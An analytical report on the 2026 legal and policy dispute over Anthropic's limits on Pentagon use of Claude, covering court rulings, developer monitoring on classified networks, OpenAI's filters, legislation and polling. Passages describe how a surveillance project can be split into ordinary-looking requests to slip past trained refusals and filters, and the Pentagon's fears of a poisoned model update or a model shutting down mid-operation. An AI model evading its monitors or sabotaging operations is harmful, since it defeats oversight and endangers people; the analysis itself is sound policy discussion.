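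The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. That is a plausible reason to stop buying Claude for military systems, which is all the designation before him covered. But it doesn't explain the government-wide ban or the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, both of which Lin also had to judge.

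The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19 and considered the company's response before refusing in June to reconsider.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticised the ruling for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

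On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts gives the judges another reason to take this one.

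### The case for leaving the decision to government

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, but accepted that a company may "decline its business". Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The two sides disagree about whether a company can sell to the armed forces and still set conditions on lawful uses.

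Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and officials have to answer for a war's legality and results. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made this argument after the April ruling, writing in a post that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted the post. Thayer had the more practical concern that commanders can't be sure what will work when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses, even if the supplier would never sabotage anything. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

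Anthropic's best reply is that a limit agreed in advance is not a veto, because the Pentagon can still buy from another supplier. Elections also give voters little control over classified uses they never hear about.

This reply works well for the two limits as written, but less well for exceptions granted by telephone. If Michael described the December meeting correctly, an officer might have had to ask a company for permission during an operation. Anthropic may have meant the offer to make its limits more flexible, but it would have given the company a say in individual military decisions. A contract could avoid this by letting a named senior official grant exceptions under written conditions and inform the company afterwards.

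### The case for letting the supplier set limits

Anthropic's side relies on the claims that a supplier may decline work, knows its product's faults, and may act where the law lags behind the technology.

Few people dispute a developer's right to decline, but declining becomes more disruptive once an army depends on the product. A company that withdraws its model during a war can endanger soldiers who had no part in the dispute. Amodei's offer to help with the transition largely answers this objection. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which might have raised the harder question of whether the government can compel a developer to supply a model without its limits.

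Amodei wrote in January that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon can answer that it tests each new Claude model itself and knows far more about war. Anthropic's position would also be stronger if it had tested Claude for autonomous attacks. Still, an army that ignores a warning about a targeting model endangers people besides itself, which supports refusing to allow autonomous attacks until good tests exist. Concern about the model's faults gives much less support to the surveillance limit, because a model that analysed Americans' data perfectly would be more dangerous to them than one that made mistakes.

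For surveillance, Anthropic relied more on the third claim. Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The obvious reply is that Congress should fill gaps in the law and may have left them deliberately. Companies with other politics could also use Amodei's argument. For instance, a developer might forbid the Pentagon from using its model to investigate discrimination in the ranks, arguing that discrimination law is out of date.

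But a contract term is much weaker than a law. It binds only the parties, Congress can override it, and the government can look for another supplier. The argument therefore justifies a company's refusal to take part, as long as the government has real alternatives. Hegseth himself said it had many. On that view, the Pentagon could have kept its authority over war by ending the contract.

The Pentagon answers that ending its own contract would not have kept Claude out of its contractors' work. This is a real problem, since contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military. But Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of excluded subcontractors.

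### What a developer can see or stop on a classified network

Michael's first argument assumed that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. Some of the public's confidence in the company's limits probably rests on a similar assumption, that it can tell when the Pentagon breaks them. Lin's order shows that Anthropic can do neither:

| Stage | What Anthropic can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
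| Before delivery | Train the model, including what it refuses | Decide whether the model passes the tests of the Pentagon and the cloud companies |
| In use | Respond to questions and reports from customers | See requests, change the model or shut it down |
| Replacement | Train a new version, or decline to supply one | Install the new version without the Pentagon's approval |

Claude Gov has a monitor that gives requests risk scores, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Lin calls the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

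The government changed its argument when this became clear. On March 17 Michael said that Anthropic would probably alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers said the Pentagon's true concern was a "poisoned" new version, not real-time access. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon decides when to install any new version and had found no sign of tampering.

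These facts weaken both the government's case and Anthropic's claim to have effective limits. If an agency used Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, Anthropic would learn of it only from the agency, a contractor, a leak or a court case. The company could then sue or refuse to supply the next version, but the agency could keep running the version it already had.

Anthropic would also have to ask questions to find out whether its limits were being followed. When one of its executives asked about a single operation, Michael cited the question as a reason not to trust the company. Other developers may conclude it is safer not to ask. Regular reports from an inspector with access to the system would help, because enforcement would then not depend on an executive asking awkward questions.

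Anthropic could still train Claude to refuse requests that plainly involve mass surveillance. But an agency can split a surveillance project into thousands of ordinary-looking requests, much as the Chinese hackers did with their attacks. And Katsas treated trained refusals as manipulation.

### Whether OpenAI's safeguards work differently

OpenAI's filters and security-cleared staff give it a more active role. If the filters work as described, OpenAI can block a request while the model is in use, which Anthropic could not do.

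In a February 27 memo to staff, which Lin's order quotes from press coverage, Amodei called the rival's safety layer "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence because he was a competitor writing hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his company. But there is good reason to doubt how much a filter can do.

**Example (invented): one request in two headquarters**

Two analysts at different headquarters ask a model to rank the same 12 vehicles by military importance. At the first headquarters, an officer spends ten minutes on each vehicle before approving an attack. At the second, software sends the ranked list straight to a launcher.

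A filter that checks only the request and the answer must treat both cases alike. To tell them apart, OpenAI's staff would have to know what happens to the list afterwards.

Filters might be better at catching domestic surveillance, at least when the data contain American names and addresses. They would have more trouble with a file of numbered phones and their locations, because it might not show whose phones they are.

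OpenAI has better means of enforcement than Anthropic, which can hardly enforce its limits. But OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control, while Anthropic's limits do not depend on the law in this way. To combine the two strengths, a contract would have to set a firm limit and give someone enough access to check that it is followed.

OpenAI's filters are also a clearer example of the danger the Pentagon attributed to Anthropic, because a company that can block requests on a live system can deny a function during an operation. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day it announced Anthropic's designation. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or expected to control the filters in practice. The choice still suggests that it cared less about a supplier's technical ability to block requests than about who decides which uses are permitted.

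### Who took over the work and what it cost

The Pentagon had potential replacements for Claude almost immediately. xAI and OpenAI signed agreements for classified systems in February, and the eight agreements announced in May added more suppliers. It is much less clear which of them took over Claude's tasks. Lin's order doesn't name a replacement at the Pentagon, but it describes one switch outside defence, in which a partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract moved to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

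The removal also went more slowly than the February announcements suggested. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said in April that the administration was reportedly still letting employees and contractors use Claude, in line with Lin's injunction. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic had suffered little harm, partly because its federal contracts had not ended. But the Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

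The NSA and NASA even began to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in April, according to news reports that Lin cites. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's models were too risky to use.

The 180-day deadline passed around September 1, shortly after Lin's final ruling and more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit's. There is no public figure for how many systems had dropped Claude by then. The surviving designation lets the Pentagon refuse Anthropic's products and bar contractors from using them in work for the department, but it doesn't forbid contractors from using Claude elsewhere. Lawyers at Blank Rome still told contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Keeping Claude out of only some projects costs money, so the designation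 may affect far more business than it legally covers.

Anthropic estimated in court that, without the injunction, the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Reuters later reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions.

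Anthropic survived the dispute. It went public in November and was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might not have survived the same treatment, and even a large one could reasonably decide that two limits it can barely enforce are not worth such a dispute.

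### Writing the limits into law

A statute would bind every supplier and remove the complaint that a company is making policy. It would also limit what an "any lawful use" clause permits, because a use that Congress had banned would no longer be lawful.

Congress has made more progress on weapons than on surveillance. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, which is close to the limit Anthropic insisted on. The House subcommittee's proposal on targeting software is more relevant to how Claude has been used. Neither had become law by early December.

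Neither would settle the surveillance dispute. Congress would have to restrict the bulk purchase and analysis of Americans' data, as Amodei proposed in June and civil liberties groups requested again in November. A warrant rule for Section 702 would not be enough, because an agency can buy location records from a broker without using Section 702.

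## What the public, company staff and specialists think

Congress is more likely to write these limits into law if voters want them. Between February 25 and March 23, 2026, six American polls covered the Anthropic dispute or the uses of AI behind it. Most respondents wanted a person to approve lethal force and opposed mass surveillance of citizens. Beyond that, answers depended heavily on wording, and hardly any questions described the uses that developers permit.

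### Human approval and autonomous weapons

The day after Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The share was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. On AI-controlled weapons, 21% wanted the US to develop and deploy them, while 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them.

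Morning Consult surveyed another 2,200 adults for the advocacy group ARI on March 6–8, a week into the war with Iran. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 72% supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can take a life, and 13% opposed it. Yet 29% agreed when asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill. So at least 16% of the sample accepted autonomous killing but did not oppose a rule against it. The second question may have confused people, because it began "Do you believe" but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

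People who want human approval don't necessarily want the weapons.

**Example (invented): what support for approval can hide**

Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 oppose all AI weapons, 15 accept them only if a person approves each attack, and 25 accept them either way. If a pollster asks whether a person should have to approve each attack, the first two groups will probably say yes. That makes 75 people, but 60 of them oppose AI weapons even when a person approves each attack.

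Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to asking about the weapons themselves. Quinnipiac reached 1,397 adults on March 19–23 by calling random telephone numbers, a method that usually gives a more representative sample than an online panel. Of these adults, 36% supported "the military using AI to select military targets" and 51% did not. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, and Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. The question doesn't mention human approval, so some people may have imagined software that proposes targets to an officer, and others a machine that fires by itself.

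### Surveillance at home

Three of the polls asked about surveillance in very different words:

| Poll | What the question described | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | The military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes" | 45% | 44% |
| ITIF | AI-powered mass surveillance, as either necessary for safety or too dangerous | 30% | 54% |
| ARI | The government using AI to "continuously track and analyze" Americans' communications and movements | 24% | 62% |

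Polling methods may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains most of it. Quinnipiac told respondents the purpose but not whom the military would watch, while ARI told them only whom the government would watch. An agency could truthfully describe the same programme either way.

Much of the opposition seems to be about surveillance of people who aren't under suspicion. In the ITIF poll, 46% said the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court warrant.

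### Foreign intelligence and opinion abroad

None of the six polls reported a question about using AI to spy only on foreigners. The closest question, in a Data for Progress survey of 1,251 likely voters on March 6–8, was about renewing Section 702. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 12% wanted Congress to renew the law unchanged, 37% only with restrictions on buying personal data, and 37% not at all. Demand Progress campaigns against warrantless surveillance, and its summary refers to "certain surveillance and monitoring activities" without saying that the targets are foreigners. Respondents may have thought mostly of their own messages.

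The best evidence from other countries is a survey that Ipsos conducted in January 2026, before the dispute became public. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report the answers of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI:

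| | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units "without human intervention" |

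Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. In all nine countries, the fully autonomous lethal system had the least support. Otherwise people made few distinctions between uses, and those who thought AI benefits society tended to favour military AI in general. A belief that machines should never decide on life and death affected support mainly for the fully autonomous system. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country couldn't do without it.

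These results suggest that people outside the US also distinguish fully autonomous weapons from other military AI. They are weaker evidence about weapons with a human in the loop, because neither question in that row mentions a person's approval. The only intelligence question is about satellite pictures of supply routes, which intrude on almost nobody's private life. A German who approves of that might still object to an American agency using a model to analyze her emails, but the survey had no question about this. It also did not include Iran, Russia or Ukraine, where people are more likely to be the targets of such systems.

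### Whether companies may set limits

In the ITIF poll, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. Given a choice, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29% said the military should have full access.

In an Economist/YouGov poll on March 6–9, which also offered two choices, 44% said companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools, and 25% said the military should be able to use them any way it wants (YouGov, 2026). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters on March 8–12, included a compromise option. Among these voters, 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted the two sides to work something out, and 17% said the military should be able to use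 the technology regardless.

ARI asked what the government should do if a company refuses to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Respondents said the government should negotiate limits or safeguards (41%), ban the company from doing business in the US (16%) or make it allow those uses (12%), and 31% were unsure. None of these questions included the simplest option, which is for the Pentagon to buy from another company.

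Change Research also described the dispute to voters, and 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. It told them that the company's rules were meant "to prevent misuse" and that Hegseth wanted companies to support national defence "without conditions", which probably helped Anthropic. Even so, Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. One of them compared Anthropic to a fork maker who forbids customers to eat with their right hand. Voters from military families leaned towards Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

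In the Data for Progress survey, 53% of respondents said the government should not be able to compel companies to provide unrestricted AI for military operations. A larger share, 66%, said the same about AI for analysing Americans' personal data, as did 52% of Republicans.

In the ITIF poll, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. The poll preceded the designation and the war with Iran, and opinion may have changed since, especially after the strike on the school in Minab.

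### When support for autonomous weapons rises

Opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when people believe an enemy has them. In a 2018 survey of American internet users by Brookings, a think tank, 30% said the US should develop AI for warfare, but 45% said so if adversaries were already doing it. In a Gallup poll described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48% to 39%, but were less opposed when the question supposed that another country was working on them.

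Michael Horowitz tested this in an experiment published in 2016 and found that support rises when a description makes the weapons seem more necessary. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016), Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer and so can't measure the "public conscience". That phrase comes from the Martens clause, a provision of the law of war that opponents of these weapons cite. Horowitz replied there that his main finding was that public opposition is "contextual", which is different from measuring attitudes without any context. Carpenter is right that an answer prompted by one sentence about an enemy is hardly a considered moral judgment. But a government that wanted such weapons would prompt the public in the same way, so the experiments are a reasonable guide to how opinion might move before a war.

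Of the concerns Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), the risk of hitting the wrong target reduced Americans' support for autonomous weapons most, by Lushenko's account. With Anja Dahlmann, they then ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

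If voters object mainly to mistakes, evidence that the weapons have become more accurate could persuade many of them to stop insisting on human approval.

### Letters from staff

In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Anthropic had refused the same two uses. The employees did not ask the companies to refuse foreign intelligence work or weapons under human oversight. More than 100 Google AI employees made a similar request in a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder.

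*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put the joint letter's final total at nearly 900 signatures. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, employs nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000. The signatories were about 0.4% of the combined workforce. They were self-selected, so the letter can't show what most staff think. Some who agreed with it may not have signed because they feared for their jobs, although the organisers let people sign anonymously. The share among AI researchers could be much higher, since most of Alphabet's staff do other work.

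In April more than 600 Google employees went further and asked the company to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), warned that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". An organiser said staff could not ensure that the Pentagon would not use Google's tools to profile individuals or target innocent civilians.

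This argument is stronger than the February letter's because it addresses how hard it is for a developer to enforce limits on a classified network. But refusing all classified work would also stop a model from translating intercepted orders for an invasion.

Google reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the day the letter became public, so this protest failed, unlike the one over Project Maven.

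### The scientists' court brief

Thirty-seven engineers, scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google asked on March 9 to file a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026). Dean was among them, and they signed as individuals. In the brief, quoted by Newswav, they argue that even the best AI of the time was not safe or reliable enough to pick and attack human targets on its own, and that nobody should be able to use it for mass surveillance of Americans.

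The signatories have expertise on the first point, and self-interest is a less likely motive because they were supporting a competitor. But their view is an expert judgment rather than a measured error rate, and it concerns the models of March 2026. On surveillance, they know what the models can do, but they have no special authority on the political question of whether a government should use them for it. Employees of both companies supported Anthropic in court again in June and described the risks of lethal weapons without human oversight (Briseño (2026), in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*).

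Other outsiders thought Anthropic's limits were too weak. The Center for Constitutional Rights and three other groups argued in their own brief that Claude was already helping the Pentagon commit war crimes in Iran, even without any fully autonomous weapon. A lawyer for one of the groups added that Anthropic's terms permit mass surveillance of non-citizens living in the US. If the ban protects only "Americans", it does leave a gap, because it would not cover a foreign student living in Chicago.

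### What officers trust

Military officers also distinguish between intelligence and attack. In the survey of American war college students mentioned earlier, Lushenko asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions that differed in purpose, accuracy, human control, casualties and regulation. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to his article for the Modern War Institute.

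On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust in AI was 0.68 when it collected intelligence, about 0.07 higher than when it carried out strikes. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most accurate versions and 0.59 for the least accurate. Officers also trusted AI more when it left people some control and when international rules governed it. They seem to have found some outside limits reassuring, although the Pentagon's leaders have presented such limits as an obstacle.

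The sample is small, and the officers answered in October 2023, when language models were far weaker. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they don't trust. So a developer can't infer that a commander who agrees to use a targeting model thinks it works.

### What opinion can settle

In every poll that offered the choice, more Americans favoured company limits than unrestricted military access. This weakens the objection that a company defies the public when it limits what an elected government may do. The objection still has some force, because officials get their authority from elections, not from polls.

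Public opinion also affects how long a rule will last. Requiring human approval for lethal force has equal support in both parties, so that rule could probably survive a change of government, although a war against an enemy with autonomous weapons would test it. Limits set by companies are less likely to last because the parties disagree about them. In the YouGov poll, Democrats supported them by 64% to 10% and Republicans opposed them by 47% to 24%.

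A developer also has to consider whom it can hire and keep. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over its Pentagon agreement, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". One resignation and a few hundred signatures don't show that a developer will struggle to recruit. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 69% of adults born in 1997 or later opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, and developers will increasingly hire from that generation.

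Opinion can't settle whether a use is safe. In the ITIF poll, 75% said AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. They may well be right, but few of them are likely to have seen a test of a targeting model, and their opinions don't change its error rate. Majority support also can't make a use right, especially when other people bear the harm. Americans can decide through their government how much surveillance of themselves to accept, but they can't consent on behalf of the people their agencies watch abroad.
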